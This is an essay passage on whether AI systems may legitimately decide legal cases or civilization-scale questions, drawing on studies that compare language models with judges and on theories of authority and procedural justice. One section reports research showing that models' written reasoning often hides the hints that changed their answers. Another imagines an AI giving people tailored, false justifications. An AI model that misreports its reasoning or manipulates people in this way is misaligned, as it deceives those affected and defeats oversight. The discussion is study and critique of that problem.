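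Delay is also a risk. Bostrom and colleagues note that states usually need years or decades to work out international rules, and that advanced AI could create dangers much faster, such as a cheap weapon able to destroy humanity. If humans would take too long to reach an agreement, a fast arbiter with known flaws could be the safer choice.

That argument is much stronger for an emergency than for deciding who owns the stars. If the stars stay useful for 10 billion years, a century of negotiation takes about one hundred-millionth of that time. People alive today have more reason to hurry, since they would like to benefit from new medicine and wealth, but that doesn't require settling who owns distant galaxies first. The main danger in waiting is that one state launches its spacecraft while the others are still negotiating.

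So the states might need an enforceable agreement not to launch. MacAskill thinks AI could also enforce treaties of limited length, and Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that resist all change except from a few sources their founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The states could let an AI stop anyone from claiming the stars early without letting it decide who gets them.

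## Does being more accurate give a machine the right to decide?

Greater accuracy is a good reason to give a program the job of deciding, but it doesn't show that the program already has the right to decide. People who would let machines decide usually argue that if a program gets more cases right than officials do, a right to a human decision leads to more wrong decisions, each of which affects someone. This argument is weakest for civilization-scale decisions, because nobody can measure accuracy on a question that comes up only once.

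### The argument from results

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, and its officials get 8% of them wrong while a program would get 5% wrong. If the agency keeps its officials, it makes 3,000 more mistakes a year, and it should be able to tell those 3,000 people what they gained from having a human decide their claims.

Huq approaches the question by considering overall accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and side effects on everyone else. He accepts that machines make mistakes but asks whose mistakes are easier to find and fix. The law professor Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that a right to a human decision could stop a government from replacing a poor system with a good one. Huq thinks that when a tool is faulty, people are due a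 better tool and not a "reliably unreliable" human.

Huq therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a program marks 1,000 claims as 95% certain to be ineligible, about 950 of them should in fact be ineligible. Huq also wants the decision to respect due process, privacy and equality, so high accuracy alone wouldn't be enough.

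However, calibration describes a group of decisions, and a person usually cares about the one that affects them. In the example, the program is perfectly calibrated and still wrongly rejects about 50 people. Bismillah Bee could have been one of them, and an audit of the whole system might have found nothing wrong. She would still need a way to show that her husband didn't own a car.

Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. He notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. This is weak evidence, since people who trade a lot are more likely both to have a dispute and to come back. He also makes exceptions for unique circumstances and fundamental value choices, and together these fit the division of the stars fairly well.

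### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Eugene Volokh's "Chief Justice Robots" extends the argument to contested lawsuits, where there is no list of correct answers to check decisions against. He proposes to judge an AI judge by its opinions, regardless of how it produced them. His test is named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. An AI and several human judges write opinions on the same cases, and evaluators read them without knowing who wrote which. The AI is good enough for the job if the evaluators find its opinions at least as persuasive as those of the average human judge.

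Lawyers already assess judges partly by how persuasive their opinions are, and a blind test removes simple prejudice against machines. But a judge who has taken a bribe can write a persuasive opinion. Evaluators who see only the opinion won't know about a witness it leaves out, so they would need the whole file. Even then, a capable language model might write one persuasive opinion for the plaintiff and another for the defendant. Both could pass, and the test wouldn't show which side should win.

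*Justice Not Found* (Paar, 2026) disputes the idea that an AI that sounds like a judge is fit to be one. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) objects even to an AI that accurately predicts what a good judge would decide, because its prediction would come from correlations in legal texts. Volokh could answer that a litigant who gets the right result has little reason to care how the AI reached it. That answer holds only if the evaluators can recognize the right result. It gets weaker as AI gets better at persuasion, because a very persuasive AI could pass Volokh's test with a bad ruling.

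### A war-crimes appeal

Experiments that give AI and human judges the same case avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change one fact at a time and see whether the ruling changes.

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. Each judge saw one of four versions, which varied in which way the precedent pointed and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic. That last difference should have had no legal effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

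In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and compared it with 31 of the judges and with law students who had decided the same case. The precedent strongly affected the decisions of both GPT-4o and the students, while sympathy didn't. The opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

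They call GPT-4o a formalist. Formalism is the view that a judge should find the legal rule and apply it to the facts, whatever the judge thinks of the outcome. Legal realists, who became influential in the United States in the early 20th century, argued that judges also rely on their sense of fairness, their experience and the likely consequences, even when their written opinions mention only rules. Many people who agree that judges do this also think they should have some freedom to do it.

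The experiment does not settle whether GPT-4o did better than the judges. Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent they used as weak, and a good lawyer gives a weak precedent limited weight, so a model that follows it closely may be applying the law too simply. But it is hard to defend judges who treat a defendant more leniently because of qualities irrelevant to the appeal.

### A car accident in Kansas

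OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the same two researchers tested it for a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. They used an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident.

Suppose two people from Nebraska collide in Kansas, and one sues the other in Wyoming. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, so the answer is Kansas law. A South Dakota court must instead apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a standard that leaves more to judgment. The researchers took this standard to require the law of the state where both people live, so their answer is Nebraska law. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, for eight versions in all.

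According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 gave the answer the researchers counted as correct 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. With only two states to choose from, random guessing would have scored about 50%. Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. The French account *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* reports that all the judges were also right in two of the eight versions.

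Other models varied a lot:

| Decision-maker | Legally correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

A model that always chose the law of the place of the accident would score 50% without guessing, because it would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong. Some judges seem to have done something similar. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to decide by the older place-of-accident rule. They may have misread the law, or they may have thought that the place of a car accident counts as a significant relationship. In the second case, the 52% partly measures how often they agreed with the researchers.

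The perfect score covers only eight versions of one legal problem, and asking GPT-5 the same question again adds little evidence about how it would handle a different problem. The original study came out in 2022, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. Federal judges normally have law clerks to research such points. With a sample of only 61 judges, the true rate for judges in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 65%.

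### Would a better judge make more exceptions?

In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). Students follow rules more strictly than experienced judges do, but few people would make them judges on that basis. Posner and his fellow researcher suspect that human judges' apparent weakness in following rules is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result.

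Suppose a woman has 30 days to appeal against a decision to stop her benefits, but files on day 31 because she was in hospital. If the statute has no exception, a formalist judge rejects her appeal. A realist judge may look for a way to hear it, perhaps by finding that the 30 days started when she could first read the decision letter.

The car accident case only partly supports this defence of the judges. The judges didn't favour the more sympathetic party, so their departures from the law don't look like mercy, although Spamann and Klerman did find some bias towards plaintiffs. Human judges also can't be relied on to soften a harsh rule. The highest Dutch administrative court took years to abandon the "all or nothing" approach to childcare benefits, though a formalist AI might never have abandoned it.

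The formalist also has a democratic argument. If an elected parliament chose a 30-day limit, a judge who quietly allows 31 has changed the law for one person, and the next claimant may get a stricter judge. People with good lawyers are probably better at appearing to deserve an exception. A hospital exception written by parliament would be fairer because everyone could use it, though parliament can't foresee every case.

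Ideally, an AI judge would follow the rule in most cases and recognize the few in which it shouldn't. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested whether language models can do this, comparing three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide according to justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Prompts to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made the models somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

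These models came out before GPT-5, and later ones may balance law and justice better. But if one line of instructions can switch an AI from following the law to seeking a just outcome, whoever writes that line makes a choice that judges now make case by case. Whether the woman with the late appeal won would depend on a setting that applied to everybody.

### Accurate compared with what?

The definition of a correct answer matters just as much in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, and uses the average of human judges' sentences as a benchmark. All the models it covers were closer to that average than the judges were. The paper concludes that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

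Suppose three judges give sentences of 6, 12 and 18 months for the same crime, an average of 12. Whatever the correct sentence is, a model that gives exactly 12 will be at least as close to it as the judges are on average. A model that only comes near the average is not guaranteed to do as well. For example, a model that gives 14 is 2 months from the average, while the judges are 4 months from it on average. But if the correct sentence is 6, the model is wrong by 8 months and the judges are wrong by 0, 6 and 12, an average of 6.

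If judges as a group punish a crime too harshly, a model that imitates their average will do the same. Its sentences will vary less than theirs, which makes the harshness harder to notice.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticize another benchmark, public opinion about what words mean. They respond to Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who asked ChatGPT about a 2024 case over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He reasoned that many judges interpret a legal text by its ordinary meaning, and that language models have learned from a huge amount of ordinary writing. Other supporters have compared models' answers with those of 2,800 people surveyed about which objects count as vehicles, a test of the textbook rule "no vehicles in the park", and found that they correlated well.

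Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model could predict public opinion closely, the judge's decision wouldn't be objective. If a sign bans vehicles from a park and a model estimates that 60% of people call a bicycle a vehicle, the judge still has to decide whether 60% is enough. The judge also has to decide whether to ask about the word "vehicle" or about the purpose of the sign, because the answers can differ. Most people would probably let an ambulance into the park even though it is obviously a vehicle.

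Their deeper objection is about legitimacy. The Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025) quotes them as saying that the method replaces a judge's ruling on what the law is with "the aggregated subjective judgments of the surveyed humans", or a model's prediction of those judgments. The people surveyed never voted on the statute, heard the parties or took responsibility for the result, so even a perfectly accurate prediction of their views would not make the ruling legitimate.

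A supporter can reply that legislators use ordinary words so that ordinary people will understand the law, which makes common usage good evidence of what they enacted. That seems right, but someone still has to weigh the evidence. Newsom agrees, and according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, he doesn't want judges to ask ChatGPT the exact question a case presents.

### Why an expert isn't automatically the boss

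In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people doesn't give someone the right to rule them. He calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. Your doctor may know much better than you do that you should stop smoking, but she can't order you to stop. By the same reasoning, an AI that was better than any judge at reaching correct rulings wouldn't thereby have the right to decide cases, even if everybody agreed on what counts as a correct ruling.

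Estlund thinks political power must be justifiable to everyone it binds, leaving aside only unreasonable objections. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, even if some people really are experts. For example, the car accident results from the experiments with AI judges could reasonably lead a formalist to appoint GPT-5 and a realist to refuse.

Estlund thinks accuracy matters too. If fairness between opinions were all that mattered, people could settle political questions by flipping a coin. He defends democracy partly because he thinks it does better than a coin, in a way that people can accept without first agreeing on who is wise. In his lecture, Posner said that in a close case, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Accuracy can't explain that preference, because a coin flip is equally accurate whether a human or a machine does it.

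The obvious reply to Estlund is that someone has to decide, and human judges don't get their authority from expertise either. They get it from being appointed under the law by a president, parliament or commission. A legislature could appoint an AI in the same way, citing the AI's accuracy as the reason. Estlund's objection is therefore much weaker against an AI that people have authorized because it is usually right than against one that claims authority just because it is right.

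Estlund himself describes a case in which someone seems to gain authority without anyone's agreement. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help her with the injured. He wrongly refuses to accept her authority, and Estlund argues that he is therefore bound as if he had agreed. An AI might have a similar claim in a sudden disaster if it clearly knew how to save people. But the flight attendant's authority lasts only as long as the emergency, so it doesn't let her decide where the passengers will live afterwards.

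### When following someone else is the better choice

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gives accuracy a more direct role. On his "service conception", an authority exists to serve the people under it. It has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following its directions than by deciding for yourself.

In one of Raz's examples, two people disagree about a debt and ask an arbitrator to settle it. The arbitrator should decide based on reasons that already apply to the two people, such as what they agreed and who has paid. Once the arbitrator rules, they should act on the ruling and not weigh it against their own views of the debt, because that would reopen the disagreement. An AI arbiter that was much better at working out who owes what would seem to qualify easily.

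Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objects that this explains when it is wise to obey, but not why anyone has a right to obedience. If you ignore an excellent financial adviser, you may retire poor, but you haven't wronged her, and she can't demand that you save more. But the loser of a dispute over a debt does owe somebody compliance, and the arbiter's accuracy doesn't explain why.

Raz can answer that people often need one decision that they will all follow. In those cases, an authority needs the ability to get people to act together as well as wisdom. If the parties, the bailiffs and the banks all follow the local court, an AI whose answers are slightly better but which nobody follows is no substitute. Raz's theory therefore supports AI arbiters less than it first appears to, because accuracy counts only if others also recognize the arbiter and follow its decisions.

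He adds two limits in later work. On some matters it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide correctly. Most people would want to choose their own spouse even if a program might choose better. People must also be able to know that an authority is reliable, because it can't help them if they can't tell it from an impostor.

### How much evidence would one ruling give?

For ordinary cases, people can learn whether an AI is reliable by keeping count. Suppose they are equally unsure whether a system is right 99% of the time or 90%. A 99% system is slightly more likely to get any given case right, so each correct ruling multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1. After n correct rulings in a row, the odds are

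1.1ⁿ to 1.

The odds pass ten to one after 25 correct rulings, since 1.1²⁵ is about 10.8. A mistake multiplies the odds by 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1, which cancels the effect of about 24 correct rulings. If the system makes one mistake, it needs 49 correct rulings to reach ten to one.

A traffic court could collect this evidence in a morning. But a 1% risk of error is high for a decision that binds humanity permanently. A system would have to make about 255 correct rulings in a row before the evidence favoured 99.9% accuracy over 99% by ten to one. The cases also need to be reasonably independent, because eight versions of one car accident provide less evidence than eight unrelated cases.

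An AI that divides the stars makes one ruling. If people first thought the AI was equally likely to be 99% or 90% accurate, and then somehow learned that the ruling was correct, the probability that it was 99% accurate would rise only from 50% to about 52%. They would learn this after the ruling had become permanent. The AI could state that it was 99% confident, but a single ruling can't show whether it is right 99% of the time when it claims that confidence.

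Its developers could test it on parts of the problem separately. The division depends on many facts, such as how fast spacecraft can travel and whether states keep similar treaties. The AI could make thousands of forecasts about technology and diplomacy, and people could check them over several years. A good record would justify trusting it on those facts, but not on whether each country or each person should get an equal share, because no later event can show which is right.

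Engineers could test a machine's judgments about values on questions where moral opinion has changed. For example, they could train a model only on texts from before 1700 and see whether it concludes that slavery is wrong. That conclusion would be strong evidence of moral insight. But there are few such questions, and markers have to rely on the moral views of their own time. Slaveholders running the test in 1700 would have marked the right answer as a mistake. For the same reason, a test today might fail an AI with better values than ours, and it would pass one that repeated our views.

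Huq's comparison between humans and machines still applies here and doesn't favour humans, because no parliament has divided the stars before either, and a conference of diplomats would also start with even odds. The lack of a record is a stronger reason to avoid a permanent ruling than to prefer a human one. If the states agreed to reconsider the division after 50 years, they would at least have one result to look at before deciding again.

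## Can a machine give people a hearing and reasons?

Software can already record what people say and write reasons for a decision. In experiments, people rate a machine's procedure as fairer when they get a hearing and can understand the decision. It is harder to know whether the reasons a language model writes are what produced its decision. For a ruling that binds everybody, an AI could hear far more people than any assembly could, but those people might not be able to follow its explanation.

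Procedural justice concerns how fairly someone reaches a decision, whatever the result. Two of its oldest requirements are that the decision-maker hear the people affected and give them reasons.

Hearings and reasons both help catch errors. If an official had listened to Bismillah Bee before denying her food, neighbours could have confirmed that her husband pulled a rickshaw. If the official had told her "your husband owns a car", she would have known what to disprove.

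Hearings and reasons also show respect. Suppose a tenant admits that she owes six months' rent, and the law requires the judge to evict her. She wants to tell the court how she lost her job. Many people would still think it wrong to evict her without letting her speak, even though nothing she says can change the outcome. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that law respects people when it treats them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

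A machine might meet one of these needs but not the other. A better database could have corrected the error about Bee's husband without anyone listening to her. But if respect requires a human listener, a more accurate machine would still not give the tenant respect.

### The case against needing a human listener

Huq doubts that either need supports a right to a human decision. He notes that the Sixth Amendment lets American defendants represent themselves in a criminal trial, which looks like a right to take part personally. But the amendment usually works by letting defendants choose a lawyer to speak for them, and those who represent themselves must follow formal rules they may not understand.

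American law also allows some decisions to be made without a hearing or without reasons. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the US Supreme Court denied a property owner a hearing over an order that raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. The court reasoned that when a rule affects many people, they can't all have a direct say and must rely on their power over those who make the rule. American criminal juries give no reasons for their verdicts.

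Huq adds that a human hearing can be humiliating. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may judge you in public in a matter of minutes, and may simply dislike you. Someone who has to describe an embarrassing illness to get a disability benefit might well prefer to tell a machine.

As for reasons, a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. Other software can already help explain an algorithm's output, sometimes better than a human reviewer could. In Huq's view, the remaining objection to machines is a wish to deal with a human. He says this wish might seem "little more than an aesthetic preference" and that the next generation may not share it.

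This is a good reply to anyone who compares a real machine with an ideal judge. But Huq treats current law as only a rough guide to what people are owed, and he admits he can't fully answer those who think the state's moral authority depends on people taking part personally. The exceptions in American law also come with substitutes for a hearing or reasons. Denver's property owners could vote, and a defendant who gets no reasons from a jury has at least had twelve citizens listen to the evidence.

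A machine must also be able to use what people tell it. Robodebt asked people for explanations, but its software could not use an explanation that came without payslips.

Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that training a language model on legal texts doesn't help it tell whether a person was in a certain place at a certain time. Suppose a tenant says she paid her rent in cash, her landlord denies it, and there are no receipts. A judge who can't tell who is right has to ask who bears the burden of proof. A model that picks the more likely story skips that step, even if it explains its choice fluently. Linna and Linna think current techniques solve some narrow problems of this sort but still fall short where a judge needs discretion or must justify each step openly. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often models make such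 mistakes.

### Giving people something to contest

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, argue that explanations matter because they let people contest a decision. European law gives people a right to an explanation in some cases but doesn't settle what a good explanation contains.

A general explanation describes how a system usually works, while a specific one explains its result in a particular case. ADELE, a pilot system that can predict the outcomes of Italian and Bulgarian cases, can't explain how it reached a particular prediction, so its users get only a general explanation. Brazil's INACIA system, which uses a language model to assess whether cases have legal merit, writes reasons for each assessment. Someone who wants to challenge a result needs specific reasons, because they can't identify an error in their own case just from knowing that the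 system is right 90% of the time.

An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful to what actually produced the result. If a benefits agency tells a man that it refused his claim because he missed two appointments, he may spend weeks proving that he attended them. That proof won't help if the real cause was something else in his file.

Anyone who values explanations because they help catch errors should therefore insist on faithful ones. Someone who values them as a sign of respect could accept less faithful ones, since the man can still take part in a reasoned argument about his appointments. Metikoš and van Domselaar reject that compromise. They favour a theory centred on treating litigants as equals, but add that litigants must have a real chance to correct mistakes. Otherwise, explanations may become "procedural sedatives" that make people feel fairly treated while the injustice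 continues.

Their standard is demanding. Most litigants and their lawyers can't inspect an AI system, so a court would have to help them. Simpler models are easier to explain faithfully but are sometimes less accurate. Limiting courts to them might also exclude language models altogether.

### A day in robot court

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) reports two experiments on how fair people think a machine's procedure is. The first, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants, chosen to resemble the US population. Each read about one case in which a man called John wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, asked for bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car, or awaited sentencing for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery.

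John lost in every version of the story. The versions differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker reached the result. Both the human and the algorithm were supposed to be very good at the job. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

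Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The algorithm scored 0.466 points lower than the human on average, and the gap didn't differ detectably between the three cases. In a second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.578 points. In that experiment, a hearing raised ratings by 0.287 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.295. Both raised ratings about as much for the algorithm as for the human.

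Added together, these averages almost exactly cancel the gap. Compared with a human who offers neither a hearing nor an understandable decision, an algorithm that offers both should score

−0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 = +0.004.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived fairness between an AI that offers a hearing and an explanation and a human who offers neither. But a human who offers both keeps the full advantage over the AI. A government could therefore use this result to defend replacing a hurried official who works only from a file with such an AI, but not to defend replacing a judge who hears people and explains the outcome.

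In this experiment, "understandable" meant only that the decision-maker used a flowchart that anybody could repeat with different facts. The experiment doesn't show that people would give the same credit to several pages of reasons from a language model. It also took place before most people had used a chatbot, and their attitudes may have changed since.

Chen and colleagues also looked at why people preferred the human. Belief that the human was more accurate explained about 29% of the gap, and belief that the human considered the facts more thoroughly explained 27%. The decision-maker's understanding of John's perspective accounted for 12%, and John's sense of having a voice for only 2%. These figures depend on strong statistical assumptions, but they suggest that the gap could shrink if people believed machines were more accurate.

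### Do people only want their mistakes fixed?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested this more directly in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). They showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied in who decided, whether applicants could appeal to a human, and what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), among other features.

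If people want an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should want it more when there are more mistakes. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% made people 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system, or about 1.4 points for each percentage point of error. Suppose people expect an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. An appeal would then remove 5 points of error from a system with a 10% error rate and 15 from one with a 30% rate, so it should raise their chances of being chosen by about 7 and 21 points respectively. The appeal should therefore add about 14 points more to the less accurate system, though this estimate is rough because people's choices don't show exactly how much they value each feature.

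The actual change was within 3 points. On average, offering an appeal made people 15.6 points more likely to choose a system, and the effect was about the same whether the system made few errors or many. The results were similar for the option to ask for a human from the start, an independent check for bias, and an explanation.

Having a human involved in the decision was worth 27.2 points, about as much as the cut in errors. Its value didn't rise with the error rate and, if anything, was lower at 30% than at 10%. People also slightly preferred a human who saw the AI's suggestions about every applicant to one who saw only the applicants the AI had passed. This preference didn't grow with the error rate, even though only the first human could accept someone the AI had recommended rejecting.

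These results fit the idea that people value procedure partly for its own sake, but they don't prove it. Applicants may trust an appeal less when they hear that a system makes many mistakes, which would hide any extra demand for correction. Wang and colleagues also left out the time and effort that real appeals take, and nobody's job depended on the answers. Even the best system in the study wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten.

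Some earlier research suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nussberger and colleagues, in which people valued being able to understand an AI's decisions however accurate it was, but rated this as less important when the AI was more accurate. This would make sense if people want explanations partly to catch mistakes. In a 2023 study of loan decisions by Yurrita and colleagues, adding a human supervisor made no difference to how fair people thought the process was. People may care much more about having a human make the decision than about having one supervise it.

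These experiments measure whether people think a procedure is fair, which is part of public acceptance. They can't show that a machine has the right to decide. John's algorithm would get the same rating if nobody had authorized its use, as long as the story didn't mention that. Chen and colleagues warn that designers could raise ratings with long hearings that never change the result, or with soothing but false explanations.

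People may also use a system they consider illegitimate. On five-point scales, the job seekers in the 2026 study rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI hiring at 3.24 on average, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. Someone who needs a job or a court ruling may have no better option.

Still, the ratings have some practical importance. Psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and an arbiter can't settle disputes if nobody obeys its rulings.

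### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Eric Posner wants a human to decide close cases, even if the decision amounts to a coin flip, so that people can argue about it. Arguing with a judge is useful only if the stated reasons affected the decision, and there is good evidence that a language model's stated reasons sometimes don't affect its decisions.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to pick (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong. The reasoning they wrote before answering looked sensible but almost never mentioned the pattern.

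Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It used newer models trained to reason at length before answering. Some questions contained a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning revealed that it had used the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Later that year METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used hints that took real work to apply, and the models' written reasoning nearly always showed that work.

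These models are now more than a year old, so the percentages may not describe current ones. But together the results suggest that a court should worry about influences that can change a model's decision without step-by-step reasoning. A model that needs 20 steps to calculate a debt will probably write most of them down, but if the name of an expensive law firm leads it to give one party more credence, its written reasons may never mention that.

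Human judges can do the same thing. In Spamann and Kloehn's war-crimes appeal, the defendant's character swayed federal judges, but they discussed only precedent and policy in their written reasons. Metikoš and van Domselaar report a related argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues that demanding a full account of a machine's inner workings is a double standard. A judge's upbringing or mood may affect a ruling, yet litigants challenge only the written reasons.

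The comparison favours machines in one respect, because people can run a machine again. To test a stated reason R, compare how often the system refuses a claim with and without it:

effect of R = P(refusal with R in the file) − P(refusal with R removed).

Suppose the system refuses the man who supposedly missed two appointments in 97% of runs on his file. An auditor removes the missed appointments from the file, and the refusal rate falls only to 95%. The auditor then changes the man's postcode, and the rate falls to 40%. The missed appointments, the stated reason for refusing him, probably weren't the main cause.

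Removing a reason and rerunning the case doesn't always show whether that reason mattered. If two reasons were each enough for a refusal, removing either one changes nothing, so the auditor has to try combinations. But the test can't be run reliably on a human judge, who would remember the case. A right to reasons from a machine would be worth much more if it included a right to have an independent auditor run this test. Without that audit, the person refused has no better access to the machine's real reasons than to a judge's, and may be more easily misled if the machine writes better than the judge.

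### Hearing eight billion people

The treaty to divide the stars would affect everyone, so in principle everyone has a claim to be heard. If each of 8 billion people spoke for ten minutes to one member of a 1,000-person assembly, and the members listened for eight hours every day, the hearings would take about 456 years. A million copies of an AI, working day and night, could finish in eight weeks.

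This weakens the reasoning in the Denver tax case, where the court refused individual hearings partly because giving everyone a direct say was impractical. An AI could interview the girl in the Azerbaijani village in her own language, ask what she meant and check that it had understood her, probably giving her more attention than any diplomat would.

If the AI mainly counted opinions, hers would be one in 8 billion, but she might have more influence if it looked for new arguments and facts. Suppose she were the only person to point out that equal shares for countries would leave out a people without a state. A good system could find that point among billions of interviews, while a busy assembly might never hear it. There is still the earlier problem of whether the AI really used her argument, which auditors could test by removing the argument and running the division again.

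The AI would also learn from the interviews what persuades each person. It could tell a religious farmer that the division honours creation and an economist that it is efficient, although neither consideration had affected the result. Everyone might feel heard and be satisfied with their own explanation, but they would have no shared reasons to debate.

### Reasons that people can share

John Rawls's idea of public reason rules out this kind of tailored justification. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argues that when citizens and officials settle the most basic political questions, they should rely on values that others can accept as free and equal citizens, rather than on one religion or philosophy. In later work he adds that they must sincerely believe the reasons they offer are sufficient. An AI that gives the farmer and the economist different justifications doesn't meet that standard,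 and neither does one whose stated reasons played no part in its decision.

Rawls also says that people should reason only from common sense and from scientific methods and conclusions that aren't controversial. If an AI divided the stars by a moral argument that no human could follow, the argument would fail this requirement even if it were correct, because citizens couldn't assess it for themselves.

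People could rely on the AI's tested predictions about spacecraft without being able to follow them, just as passengers rely on aeroplanes whose engineering few of them can check. Rawls also allows officials to rely on settled science. But a good record on facts doesn't show that the AI will choose a fair rule, and for that part of the ruling, "the AI is usually right" isn't a reason people can examine.

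So the AI might have to use a simpler argument than the best one it can find. "Each person gets an equal share, because nobody did more than anyone else to create the stars" is short, and people can dispute it. A simpler argument could make the ruling less accurate, if there is a correct answer, but people would know what they were accepting or rejecting.

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Jürgen Habermas argues that law is legitimate only if the people it affects could agree to it in a reasoned discussion, under procedures that let citizens see themselves as its authors. This requires more than giving people reasons they can follow. If an AI interviewed eight billion people privately, they would not be discussing the law with each other. The girl in Azerbaijan would never have to answer someone from India who wanted a different rule, and neither could change the other's mind. The AI might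 predict what they would have agreed on, but that would not make them the law's authors.

Habermas relies on public debate among citizens, the press and associations to influence parliaments, which then make law. He doesn't expect eight billion people to hold one conversation, which would be impossible. An AI could help with this process without deciding anything.

Google DeepMind has tried this on a small scale with a system called the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024). Members of small British groups wrote down their views on a political question, and the AI drafted a statement for the group. The members criticised the draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

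The same method could give people some part in dividing the stars. The AI would publish a single draft and set of reasons for everyone, and people would debate it with each other for several years before anything took effect. If the girl's point about stateless peoples persuaded enough of them, the AI would have to answer it publicly in the next draft.

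## Must the one who judges be human?

Some arguments for a human judge would still apply even if machines made no mistakes, heard everyone and gave honest reasons. According to these arguments, a judge must be able to stand where the defendant stands, show mercy, respect the defendant's dignity, or bear responsibility for condemning someone. They are strongest in criminal trials. But each is an argument for a judge with some quality that humans usually have, so a machine with that quality would qualify and a human without it would not.

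Suppose a nurse addicted to morphine stole some from her hospital. She admits the theft, and everyone agrees that the correct sentence under the law is 12 months in prison. A machine that applied the law perfectly would also give her 12 months. What would she lose if the machine sentenced her instead of a human judge?

### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their answer on "role-reversibility", the idea that whoever judges should be able to end up in the place of the person judged. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

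1. In a democracy, citizens are equals who rule themselves, and no separate class rules them.
2. A criminal court lets some citizens punish another, which looks like a breach of that equality.
3. It isn't a breach if the roles could be reversed. A juror who convicts the nurse lives under the same law and could one day stand trial before a jury that includes nurses.
4. Nobody can try or imprison a machine, so it can't change places with her.
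5. When a machine sentences her, she is therefore no longer under the rule of her equals, even if the sentence is correct.

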